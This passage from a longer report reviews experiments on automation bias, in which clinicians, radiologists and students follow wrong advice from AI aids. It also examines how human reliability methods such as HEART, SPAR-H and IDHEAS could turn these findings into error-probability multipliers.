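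Researchers in aviation and process control had mostly held that automation bias occurs only when several tasks compete for attention. The students in this experiment showed it with only one task, apart from a brief interruption in some scenarios. Neither the interruptions nor longer patient histories and medicine lists had a detectable effect. But students without alerts missed about as many dangerous medicines in the short scenarios as in the long ones, so the long scenarios may not have been much harder.

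In a separate review, also from 2017, Lyell and Coiera proposed that automation bias depends on how hard it is to verify the aid's output, even when the person has nothing else to do. That would help explain why some single tasks produce automation bias and others don't. It doesn't explain why 64% of students dropped a safe medicine when a reference work that could have settled the question was one click away. Lyell and colleagues conclude that verification is the key to preventing these errors, but acknowledge that attempts to get people to verify more have had little success.

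### Reading mammograms and scans

Some of the highest error rates come from a study of a simulated AI product for reading mammograms (breast X-rays). Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, the AI suggested the right category for the first ten images, so that the radiologists would come to trust it, and the wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

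When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 80.2% of the images incorrectly, and very experienced readers 54.5%. The study is usually quoted as showing a fall in accuracy from about 80% to about 20%, which can mislead because the 80% was measured with right suggestions, not with radiologists working alone. If right suggestions helped them, their unaided accuracy was lower than 80%, and the ratio of about 4 between inexperienced readers' error rates with wrong and right suggestions is too high to use as a multiplier on the unaided error probability.

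*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, has the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries with and without AI. The "without AI" column gives the share of readings in which they saw something suspicious in scans where the AI's finding was false.

| Readers | Mammograms rated wrongly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated wrongly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans wrongly suspected, without AI | Brain scans wrongly suspected, false AI finding |
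|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% | 36.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% | 36.7% | 36.7% |

For brain scans, the risk ratio falls from 2.1 among inexperienced readers to 1.3 in the middle group and 1.0 among the most experienced. Each underlying percentage comes from only 30 readings, so wrong advice may well have had a moderate effect on the most experienced readers that the experiment was too small to detect. Still, both studies suggest that experience protects readers of medical images, in contrast with the experiment in which experienced pilots made more omission errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, found the same tendency with much smaller effects. Wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6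 points among students.

Pilots and radiologists may differ because the experiments tested different errors. In these imaging studies the AI offered a wrong finding, which an expert may recognise as implausible. It is less clear that expertise helps when the aid misses something, because there is no wrong finding to reject. Older research on software that marks possible cancers on mammograms shows that failing to mark one can also do harm. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had recognised when reading without the software.

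The studies of such software in Goddard's review disagree. In four of them, inaccurate output made readers both miss more disease and raise more false alarms, while four others found that the software reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Some found no automation bias. Moberg's 2001 study, one of these, attributed its result mostly to the fact that the software's false alarms looked different from the spots that people find suspicious, so readers could easily dismiss them. If that explanation is right, an aid would be more dangerous when its errors resemble human ones.

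### Diagnosis with current AI

The largest of the recent trials found an effect close to the one in the meta-analysis. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. They saw two cases without AI and six with it, and in three of those six the researchers had made the AI systematically biased.

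Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3 (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). The biased model therefore raised the error rate from 27.0% to 38.3%, a risk ratio of 1.4. When participants were also shown which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3, a difference that could easily be chance.

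The ratio in this trial depends on the comparison group, because the trial had both a no-AI condition and a standard AI model. It is 1.4 compared with participants working alone and 1.6 compared with participants using the standard model. HRA needs the first comparison, but several of the newer studies only allow the second.

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians and planted none for the other 22.

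The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%, a raw gap of 11.6 percentage points. Summaries of the trial tend to quote the statistically adjusted gap of 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Researchers disagree about what the trial measured, since the control group also had ChatGPT and the experiment didn't compare ChatGPT's bad advice with bad advice from anyone else.

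Both gaps are differences in a composite score, not in error probabilities. According to *Trust or Verify* (2025), the trial's registration, the score covers the three diagnoses a physician considers most likely, the findings for and against them, the final choice and the proposed next steps. A physician could lose 14 points without getting any diagnosis wrong. The secondary outcome, the accuracy of the final diagnosis, is more useful for risk analysis. It was 90.5% in the control group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. The raw error rates are 9.5% and 23.9%, which gives a risk ratio of 2.5.

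Even that probably understates the effect of the planted errors. The planned comparison covered all six cases, and in three of them both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap comes from the other three, where the error rate among participants shown the planted errors would be about 38%, four times the control group's. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the rest could not have followed advice they hadn't read. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a more recent trial with 72 physicians and a similar design, found that warnings and confidence signals raised scores by 7.6 points.

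Other recent experiments found rates both above and below these. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians got 60% of diagnoses wrong when the AI was wrong and 37.5% when it was right, again a ratio of 1.6. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations, though they reported trusting them less. The same paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying images relied mostly on their own judgment. Specialists doing a familiar task may need the advice less.

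Newer meta-analyses don't settle the size of the effect because they don't measure it separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials of clinicians working with language models and estimated the collaboration's average performance across good and bad advice. That average can improve while the miss probability rises, as happened with Skitka's students. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want future trials to prioritize measures of safety and error.

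## Is the cause automation, or bad advice from any source?

In the few experiments that give people the same wrong advice and change only its label, people follow a human expert about as readily as a machine. This supports critics who think "automation bias" is the wrong name for much of what the clinical trials measure, but it doesn't change how often the errors occur. Whether the critics' point matters to a risk analyst depends on what the analyst compares the aided reviewer with.

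### Four comparisons

Suppose that reviewers who get wrong advice from an aid err on 40% of a set of cases. An experimenter could compare that 40% with four other error rates on the same cases. The figures here are invented:

| Comparison group | Error rate | Risk ratio for the aid's wrong advice | What the ratio isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 20% | 2.0 | the harm done by the wrong advice |
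| Correct advice from the aid | 8% | 5.0 | that harm, plus the lost benefit of correct advice |
| The same wrong advice from a person | 38% | 1.05 | the effect of the adviser being a machine |
| The same wrong information, no source named | 32% | 1.25 | the effect of presenting it as the aid's advice |

A risk model needs the multiplier that compares wrong advice with no advice, because its baseline is the miss probability for a person working without the aid. With a baseline of 0.20 and a multiplier of 2.0, the miss probability is 0.20 × 2.0 = 0.40. A multiplier of 5.0 would raise it to 1.0, making failure certain. A multiplier of 1.05 would give 0.21, and the analyst would conclude that the aid's wrong advice is almost harmless.

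An analyst can still use the comparison with correct advice if they know how much correct advice helps. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the standard AI cut errors by a factor of 1.12. The biased AI's risk ratio was 1.6 against the standard AI, and dividing that by 1.12 recovers its risk ratio of 1.4 against no AI. An analyst can't make this correction for the Qazi trial of physicians using ChatGPT because it had no unaided group.

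Comparing an automated aid with a human adviser is useful to a manager deciding whether to replace the adviser with the aid. The manager would also need to know how often each is wrong.

### The objection to the Qazi trial

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the Qazi trial shows the known effect of inaccurate information rather than automation bias. If they are right, the physicians would have done just as badly had the same errors come from a colleague or appeared unattributed in the case notes. The trial can't rule this out, because it tested no other source of bad advice.

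The trial's team still uses the term. Its follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, defines automation bias as "the uncritical acceptance of automated output" and aims for "trust calibration", which means matching scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation. The follow-up doesn't answer the objection, because both groups saw ChatGPT's recommendations and only one also saw ratings of how accurate those recommendations were. The ratings helped, but similar ratings might help just as much with a colleague's advice.

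A better defence of the term "automation bias" might be that machine advice is written differently from human advice. NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap" because language models can produce errors that sound plausible. If ChatGPT's errors are more persuasive than a colleague's because they are better written, an experiment that attributes identical text to both cannot detect that effect. A fair test would also need wrong advice that people had written in their own style.

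### Changing only the label

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments on advice in public sector decisions. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They did not find that participants deferred more to the algorithm.

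The second experiment had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. In the third experiment, civil servants also deferred no more to the algorithm than to a person, but the effect of the teacher's ethnicity did not reappear.

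Physicians reading X-rays behaved similarly in *Do as AI say*. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but its errors evidently still misled them.

Whether advice is labeled as AI or human may matter a little to people with less expertise. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* covers a study in which non-specialists performed 5.66% better when the advice carried an AI label instead of a human one. The gain for specialists was 3.41% and could have been chance. The advice was correct, so the study did not test whether the AI label would also have made bad advice more harmful.

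All these experiments put advice in front of people, so they bear on commission errors. Omission errors happen when people stop looking because they rely on something else to detect problems. Skitka compared students with and without an aid and concluded that the effect is unique to automated settings. The comparison doesn't establish that, because no student had a human lookout instead of the aid. Her report also cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors when they shared the watch in groups of three as when they watched alone. The cause may be reliance on any lookout, human or machine.

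### When the evidence is in plain view

Skitka also tested for a preference for machines by asking 200 students to make decisions in written scenarios. In the aircraft version, the computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made 18 choices between the two engines. The stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges was 90%, 80% or 50%, and the nearest airport was either close or far. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so someone with no overall preference would average zero.

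The group averages were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for a car with a possible engine fault and 0.04 for a nuclear reactor that might be overheating. Students tended to side with the more reliable source. But individual students did have leanings. In the aircraft scenario, the most common personal averages were +0.33 and −0.33, which correspond to following the computer 12 times and 6 times out of 18.

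In the car and reactor scenarios, Skitka also varied which source called for action. Students followed the reactor's computer in about 68% of their choices when only the computer called for a shutdown, and followed the gauges in about 69% when only the gauges did. They seem to have favored shutting down regardless of which source called for it.

This complicates Skitka's earlier flight experiments, where the aid wrongly directed students to act and the gauges usually indicated that they should do nothing. Part of the 65% commission rate may therefore come from a preference for action. That preference can't explain all commission errors, because Lyell's medical students also obeyed false warnings *not* to prescribe a safe medicine 64% of the time.

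Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they act before checking the other evidence, rather than because they see it and discount it. But the scenarios gave students the contradictory reading and told them how far to trust it, whereas finding such evidence and judging its reliability is much of a reviewer's job. Failure to look also can't explain why 11 people in the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues followed the wrong diagnosis after opening every reading they needed.

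### When is following the aid a mistake?

In Skitka's flight simulation, students knew that the gauges were always right, so following a directive that the gauges contradicted was a mistake. Goddard's GPs, by contrast, would have done better by accepting every recommendation from their simulated aid, even though they would then have caught none of its errors. The aid was right in 70% of cases, and with its help the GPs prescribed correctly in 58.3%.

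A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of 10,000 components are faulty, and an aid and a reviewer judge each one independently. The aid is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, on faulty and sound components alike. They disagree about 2,300 components. The aid is right about 1,900 of these and the reviewer about 400, so when they disagree, the probability that the aid is right is

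(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83.

A reviewer who can't tell the 400 disagreements where the aid is wrong from the 1,900 where it is right should always defer to it. Deferring leaves 500 errors instead of the 2,000 the reviewer would make alone, but it raises the probability of missing an error by the aid from 0.20 to 1. The multiplier is 5, even though the reviewer reasoned correctly.

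If only 1% of 10,000 components are faulty, the same aid flags 95 of the 100 faulty components and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. Among the flagged components that look sound to the same reviewer, 19 are faulty and 396 are not. The aid is still right 95% of the time overall, but when it flags a component that the reviewer would pass, it is right less than 5% of the time.

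Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, argue that over-reliance is often a failure to make this adjustment. They treat it as a form of base rate neglect, in which people judge a probability from the evidence in front of them and ignore how common the thing was to begin with. The correct calculation uses Bayes' rule:

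P(fault, given a flag) = recall × P(fault) / [recall × P(fault) + false-positive rate × P(no fault)].

Recall is the share of faulty components that the aid flags, here 0.95, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound ones it flags, here 0.05. People can misjudge the chance that a flagged component is faulty by assuming that faulty and sound components are equally common, or by confusing that chance with recall. In this example, either mistake gives 95% instead of 16%.

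Mikhaylova and colleagues also criticise the common rule of thumb that people should rely on an aid about as often as it is right. If an aid is right 80 times in 100, someone could follow that rule by accepting all 20 wrong recommendations and 60 of the 80 right ones. On yes-or-no questions, that person would be right only 60 times.

Base rate neglect explains some cases of over-reliance better than others. A student in Manzey's experiment who sided with the aid despite contrary readings arguably made the opposite error, giving too much weight to a base rate, the aid's record of 18 correct diagnoses, and too little to the evidence in the case. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface where users enter their own probability estimate and then see the Bayesian calculation, but they have not yet tested whether it reduces over-reliance.

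Whether to act on a flag also depends on the stakes. Acting on a flag that has a 4.6% chance of being right is sensible if missing a fault does more than about 21 times as much harm as acting needlessly. Skitka's students shut down the reactor more readily when a missed fault could have released radioactivity, which may have been reasonable.

### Agreement is not influence

An organisation can easily record how often reviewers agree with an aid, but two competent judges will often agree without influencing each other. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement from influence with the same before-and-after design that Goddard used. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. Automation bias is the switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and Goddard also considered this switch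 the clearest measure of it.

The influence index is the rise in agreement with the AI after people see its advice, with both figures corrected for chance. The automation-bias ratio is the odds of abandoning a right answer for wrong advice divided by the odds of keeping it. Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four medical studies:

| Study | Readers | Final answers that agreed with the AI | Influence index | Automation-bias ratio |
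|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| ECGs | 21 | 79% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The MRI readers agreed with the AI 71% of the time, although it had almost no influence on them. Readers working alone were right 79% of the time and the AI 80%, so on a yes-or-no question the two would have agreed on about 67% of scans even if their errors were independent.

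The automation-bias ratio is the number of right answers readers abandoned divided by the number they kept, so the ECG figure of 0.30 means they abandoned roughly three for every ten they kept. An analyst who multiplied an error rate by 0.30 would mistakenly conclude that wrong advice prevents 70% of errors.

Campagner and colleagues see no significant sign of automation bias when the ratio is below or close to 1. That threshold is too lenient for risk analysis, since advice that never misled anyone would score 0. A reviewer with an unaided error probability of 0.10 and a ratio of about 0.5 gives up roughly one right answer in three. If the reviewer's wrong first answers stay wrong, the miss probability is about 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.40, four times the baseline.

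Another measure, appropriate influence, compares how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice with what chance would predict. The MRI readers scored −0.59, apparently much worse than chance, but the score may partly reflect initial confidence that was too high to rise. When the reader and the AI are both right, the reader gets credit only for becoming more confident, and the measure's chance model sets the probability of that at one half. A radiologist who was certain from the start can't become more confident, and so gets no credit for agreeing with correct advice.

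Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice may itself change how they use it. Mikhaylova and colleagues note that this order can reduce over-reliance, though it can also make people ignore good advice. It also makes people examine the case first, a step an over-reliant reviewer might otherwise skip. Studies that use this order may therefore underestimate over-reliance in workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start.

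### Which disputes change the multiplier?

The dispute over the source of the advice doesn't change the multiplier, provided the baseline comes from people who had no advice. If Zwaan and colleagues are right, analysts could also use experiments on bad advice from people to supplement the scarce data on aids. Whether following the aid was rational doesn't change the multiplier either. It does affect the remedy, because persuading the reviewer in the first components example to defer less would create more errors than it prevented.

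The estimated error rate does depend on the disputed question of whether people miss errors because they don't look at the evidence. If that is the main cause, a rate from an experiment where people had to click to see the evidence will be too high for a workplace that displays it beside the advice. A preference for action also matters, because a rate measured with false alarms may not apply to false reassurance.

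A dispute over what to call the problem can lead to a numerical mistake. An analyst who treats the aid's wrong advice as just another kind of bad information might apply SPAR-H's multiplier of 50, which is meant for missing or misleading instruments.

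## How do human reliability methods turn experiments into multipliers?

Developers of human reliability methods look for studies that report error rates with and without some condition, divide one rate by the other, and use their judgment to choose a single multiplier. The methods HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS differ in how much they rely on experiments or on experts. None of them has a multiplier for automation bias. IDHEAS has several entries that an analyst might choose for a reviewer facing a wrong recommendation, but the resulting human error probability can be below 3% or above 100%, depending on the choice.

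### HEART

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) dates from 1985. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023), a review for the US nuclear regulator, describes its steps. An analyst first matches the task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal HEP, and then goes through a list of 38 "error-producing conditions", HEART's version of PSFs. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, such as 17 for being unfamiliar with the task or about 11 for time pressure.

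Few conditions apply in full, so the analyst also judges how far each one applies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shrinks the multiplier accordingly:

effect = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1.

The HEP is the nominal value multiplied by all the effects. Suppose the nominal HEP is 0.01, unfamiliarity applies at 0.25 and time pressure at 0.5. Their effects are 16 × 0.25 + 1 = 5 and 10 × 0.5 + 1 = 6, so the HEP is 0.01 × 5 × 6 = 0.30. An analyst who rated unfamiliarity at 0.5 would get an HEP of 0.54.

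The maximum multipliers come from published experiments and a good deal of judgment. For the 2016 revision, described in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams screened about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources and kept 180. A study had to have at least ten participants per condition, people representative of the working population, and usable error data, which ruled out studies that measured only reaction times. For each condition, Bell and Williams looked at how the results clustered and estimated the worst case, using expert judgment to deal with outliers.

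They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six multipliers and added two conditions. Some of the unchanged conditions had new supporting evidence, while for others nobody had published anything to challenge the old figure. Some of the revisions also rest on little evidence. The multiplier for each unnecessary extra team member rose from 1.03 to 1.2 because of one new study, in which learner drivers failed their test 1.29 times as often when another person was present.

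Several automation experiments would probably meet the same criteria. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues, with 457 clinicians, has a risk ratio of 1.4. Lyell's experiment with 120 medical students has risk ratios of 1.6 for omission errors and 8.7 for commission errors, but it would qualify only if final-year students count as representative of working doctors. The brain scan experiment would not meet the criteria because it had only nine readers.

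An analyst following a worst-case rule would choose 8.7 as the maximum, or even the shaky ratio of about 14 among Skitka's students. To get from a maximum of 8.7 to the 1.3 in the meta-analysis of clinical studies, the analyst would have to set the proportion at about 0.04. The result would then depend far more on the analyst's judgment of the proportion than on the experiment behind the maximum. Using the aid's error rate as the proportion would be wrong, because the risk model already multiplies by that rate and the analyst would be counting it twice.

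### SPAR-H

SPAR-H multiplies a base error rate by a factor for each of eight performance shaping factors (PSFs): available time, stress, experience and training, complexity, ergonomics, procedures, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each level of a PSF has a fixed multiplier, with no sliding scale between levels.

According to Baweja and colleagues, SPAR-H's developers chose the multipliers after an extensive literature review and calibrated the two base rates against two older HRA methods. An experiment therefore influences SPAR-H only through the developers' interpretation of the literature. The developers also treat the eight PSFs as independent, while acknowledging that nobody knows whether they are. Multiplying several large numbers can give an HEP above 1, which SPAR-H corrects for.

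### IDHEAS

IDHEAS, the newest of the three, comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, sets out the version that analysts apply. It divides a task into five mental and practical functions: detecting information, understanding it, making a decision, carrying out an action and coordinating with other teams. Each function that the task requires can fail, and the analyst calculates a probability for each failure:

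P(failure) = P(base) × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R.

The base probability depends on three PSFs: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Each contributes an HEP of its own, and they combine as

P(base) = 1 − (1 − P(familiarity)) × (1 − P(information)) × (1 − P(complexity)).

If none of the three causes any difficulty, the base probability is 0.0001 for detection and action and 0.001 for the other functions. The remaining 17 PSFs have weights (the w's in the formula), which are ratios of error rates. R accounts for people's chance to notice and correct their own failure. Its default is 1, which gives no credit for recovery, and a value of 2 would halve the probability of error. The NRC provides no standard values for R and warns that recovery is less likely if it depends on the same circumstances that caused the failure.

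Suppose an operator has to understand a fault that requires a high level of comprehension (0.01), under time pressure (weight 2) and with an ambiguous procedure (weight 5). The probability of misunderstanding it is

0.01 × (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.06.

The analyst repeats this for the other functions and works out the probability that at least one of them fails. A further term covers the chance that the operator does everything correctly but runs out of time.

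The numbers come from a database that Xing and colleagues compiled from nuclear operations and simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment. They sorted the data into 27 tables, 20 of them for individual PSFs. To derive values for IDHEAS, they assessed the data points, separated the effects of different conditions when one measured error rate reflected several, and checked and calibrated the results.

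A good control group does some of that separation in advance. For example, Skitka's aided and unaided students had the same joystick task, so distraction from it can't explain the difference between their miss rates.

The literature often shows that a condition is harmful without giving error rates. IDHEAS then uses a placeholder weight of 1.1 if there is only qualitative evidence of harm, or 1.2 if there are performance data that cannot be converted into error rates. If the Qazi trial of physicians using ChatGPT had reported only its composite scores, automation bias would get a weight of 1.2.

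Readers can easily mistake the placeholders for evidence of a small effect. The staffing table gives a placeholder weight of 1.1 to a lack of peer checking, for instance when no independent reviewer is available. The work processes table gives a weight of 10 to missing or ineffective peer checking, for detection and action. The two entries describe nearly the same situation, so an analyst's choice of table can change the estimate almost tenfold.

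At the other end of the range, poor prioritization and scheduling of work has a weight of 50 for understanding and decisions. That figure came from three experts in a formal elicitation in 2021, so a large weight in the tables doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has measured a large effect. NRC tells analysts to document the uncertainty when they use this weight.

### Adding or multiplying

The operator in the IDHEAS example, with weights of 2 and 5, had an error probability of 0.06. With the same base and multipliers, SPAR-H would give 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.10. The gap widens quickly as conditions get worse. With two factors of 10, adding them as IDHEAS does gives 19 times the base, while multiplying them as SPAR-H does gives 100 times.

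For automation bias, the choice between multiplying and adding can matter more than the exact size of the multiplier. Suppose other conditions have already raised a reviewer's error probability tenfold, and wrong advice has a multiplier of 1.4. Multiplying raises the total factor from 10 to 14, or by 40%. Adding, as the IDHEAS formula does, raises it from 10 to 10.4, or by only 4%.

Baweja and colleagues looked for a technical basis for either rule and found little. They interviewed eight of the nine HRA method developers and researchers they contacted. The interviewees had no strong mathematical argument for multiplying and described it mainly as a historical convention. Bell and Williams even call HEART an "additive factors method", although its formula multiplies.

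Experiments that test combinations of factors mostly support adding their effects. Studies of heat combined with noise, for example, rarely found that the two stressors together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. But most of this research covers only one or two factors at a time, and much of it measures performance in general. All but one of the interviewees also believed that PSFs influence one another. The review recommends experiments on sets of three PSFs to find out how.

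Baweja and colleagues suggest that adding is appropriate if PSFs are independent and that multiplying may be appropriate if they interact. But if an aid's wrong advice doubles the error rate whether or not the reviewer is tired, multiplying would be the correct rule even though many people would call the two factors independent. An analyst needs to know whether wrong advice adds a roughly constant number of errors or increases the existing number by a roughly constant percentage.

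The automation experiments give only weak evidence on whether time pressure and wrong advice compound each other. In the pathology experiment described earlier, time pressure didn't change the number of harmful switches, which suggests that they don't. But the 2010 review of complacency found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, which suggests that they do. I would calculate the result with and without compounding and report the range.

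Adding the weights can still give probabilities above 1, because the weights can be large. When Baweja and colleagues simulated combinations of conditions in IDHEAS, this happened for about 1% to nearly 50% of the combinations, depending on which function failed.

### Where automation bias might fit

No entry in the 2022 IDHEAS tables mentions automation bias. Several come close:

| IDHEAS entry | Value | Function affected |
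|---|---|---|
| Bias or preference for wrong strategies, or a mismatched mental model | base HEP 0.026 | understanding, decisions |
| Key information is misleading or inaccurate | base HEP 0.3 | understanding, decisions |
| Conflicting information, cues or symptoms | base HEP 0.1 | understanding |
| No alarm or instruction, so people must actively search | base HEP 0.05 | detection |
| The system's behavior or failure modes are opaque | weight 2 | understanding |
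| Unclear division of work between people and automation | weight 9 | action |
| Ending data collection too early, due to poor training on system failures | weight 15 | understanding |
| No guidance to seek confirming data when data may mislead | weight 30 | understanding, decisions |

We can try these on the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, in which 43% of the aided students followed the aid's one wrong diagnosis. Analysts who had never seen that result might estimate 0.026 if they called the problem bias, 0.1 if they focused on the conflict between the aid and the readings, or 0.3 if they treated the aid's diagnosis as misleading key information. Combining bias with early termination of data collection gives 0.026 × 15 = 0.39, which is close to the observed rate. Adding the weight for missing guidance gives 0.026 × (1 + 14 + 29) = 1.14.

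The 0.39 would be hard to justify in advance, even though it looks like a success. The students were well trained, and most of those who made the error had opened every reading they needed. The weight for missing guidance doesn't apply, because the experimenters had told the students to check the diagnosis.

These entries generally fit automation bias poorly because their largest weights are for organizations that don't train people or don't tell them to verify. Automation bias also occurs in people who have been trained and told to verify. Lyell's medical students, for example, often followed false alerts despite being told to check them. In IDHEAS, a workplace with good procedures and training gets a weight of 1 for both, so the analyst may be left with 0.026.

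Omission errors have a similar gap. The entry for people who must search without an alarm has an HEP of 0.05. That is close to the 3% of unannounced events that Skitka's unaided students missed, but her aided students missed 41%. The entry suits someone who knows that no alarm is coming, not a reviewer who expects an aid to raise one.

The weight of 9 for an unclear division of work between people and automation is the only one of these entries that names automation, but it applies only to carrying out actions. It could cover an operator who fails to close a valve because the automation seemed to control it, but not a reviewer who misjudges a recommendation.

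According to NRC, the base values come from data on people who check their own work or have colleagues checking it. A reviewer who works alone and tends to skip the check may have a higher error rate than the base values, even before the analyst applies any weight.

### Idaho's reactor simulator

The closest thing to a measured automation multiplier in nuclear HRA comes from an Idaho National Laboratory study, *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*. At the NRC's request, Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) reanalyzed data from Rancor, a simplified reactor simulator. Fifteen licensed operators and 15 students did each of three reactor startup scenarios. Automation handled the controls throughout the first scenario. Participants moved the control rods by hand in the second and controlled the feedwater by hand in the third.

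The researchers labeled each task as automated or manual and recorded whether the participant made an error. They then used logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to relate errors to task type. They report that human error probabilities (HEPs) were 2.65 times as high for automated tasks as for manual ones. The ratio was 4.12 for students alone and 1.68 for licensed operators, though the result for operators was not statistically significant.

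It is unclear what these numbers are, because the results table labels them "regression coefficients" but the text treats them as ratios of HEPs. In a logistic regression, the coefficient is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio. If the label is correct, the odds ratios are e^2.651, or about 14, for everyone and more than 60 for students. That is hard to believe, because the same analysis found a correlation of only 0.094 between automation and error among students. An odds ratio above 60 would be compatible with such a weak correlation only if errors were extremely rare or nearly all the tasks were automated.

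More likely, the software had already converted the coefficients and the numbers are odds ratios. They would then overstate the ratios of HEPs unless errors were rare. For example, if students made errors on 10% of manual tasks, an odds ratio of 4.12 would mean errors on 31% of automated tasks, which is a risk ratio of 3.1.

The statistical evidence is also weak. Park and colleagues used a 90% confidence level instead of the usual 95%. Each participant contributed many tasks, and a standard logistic regression treats those as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The result for licensed operators, 1.68, would be a substantial increase if it were real, so it doesn't show that expertise removes the effect. Park and colleagues offer expertise only as a possible explanation.

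Even a precise ratio would not be a multiplier for automation bias, because the experiment compared automatic with manual control and the automation was not giving anyone wrong advice. While power was rising, participants had to watch the core temperature and use bypass valves to keep it below 399°C, or the reactor would shut down. The errors arose because many students stopped watching the temperature when the rods were moving automatically. This is closer to complacency, and it concerns a related task that the automation wasn't handling.

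The ratio also applies to each task, and automatic rod control involved fewer tasks than manual control. If automation halved the number of tasks in a start-up, a ratio of 2.65 per task would become about 1.3 per start-up, so applying 2.65 to the whole start-up would overstate the harm.

A different simulator study tested something much more like automation bias. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment by Taylor and colleagues on a computerized procedure system, which evaluates for the operators whether each step's conditions hold. The experimenters made that evaluation fail. The operators always double-checked the steps, but they still sometimes missed the system's wrong indications. Such errors may be especially hard to detect when the system wrongly shows what the operators expect to see. The same thing may have happened to some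 of Manzey's students. Fernandes and colleagues give no error rate, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't provide a multiplier.

### Proposals for an automation factor

HRA specialists have noticed the gap. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) considers where AI could go in existing methods. An analyst could put it under task complexity, the operator's training, or ergonomics, which in SPAR-H already includes the adequacy of software. It could even go under teamwork if people ever come to treat an AI system more like a colleague.

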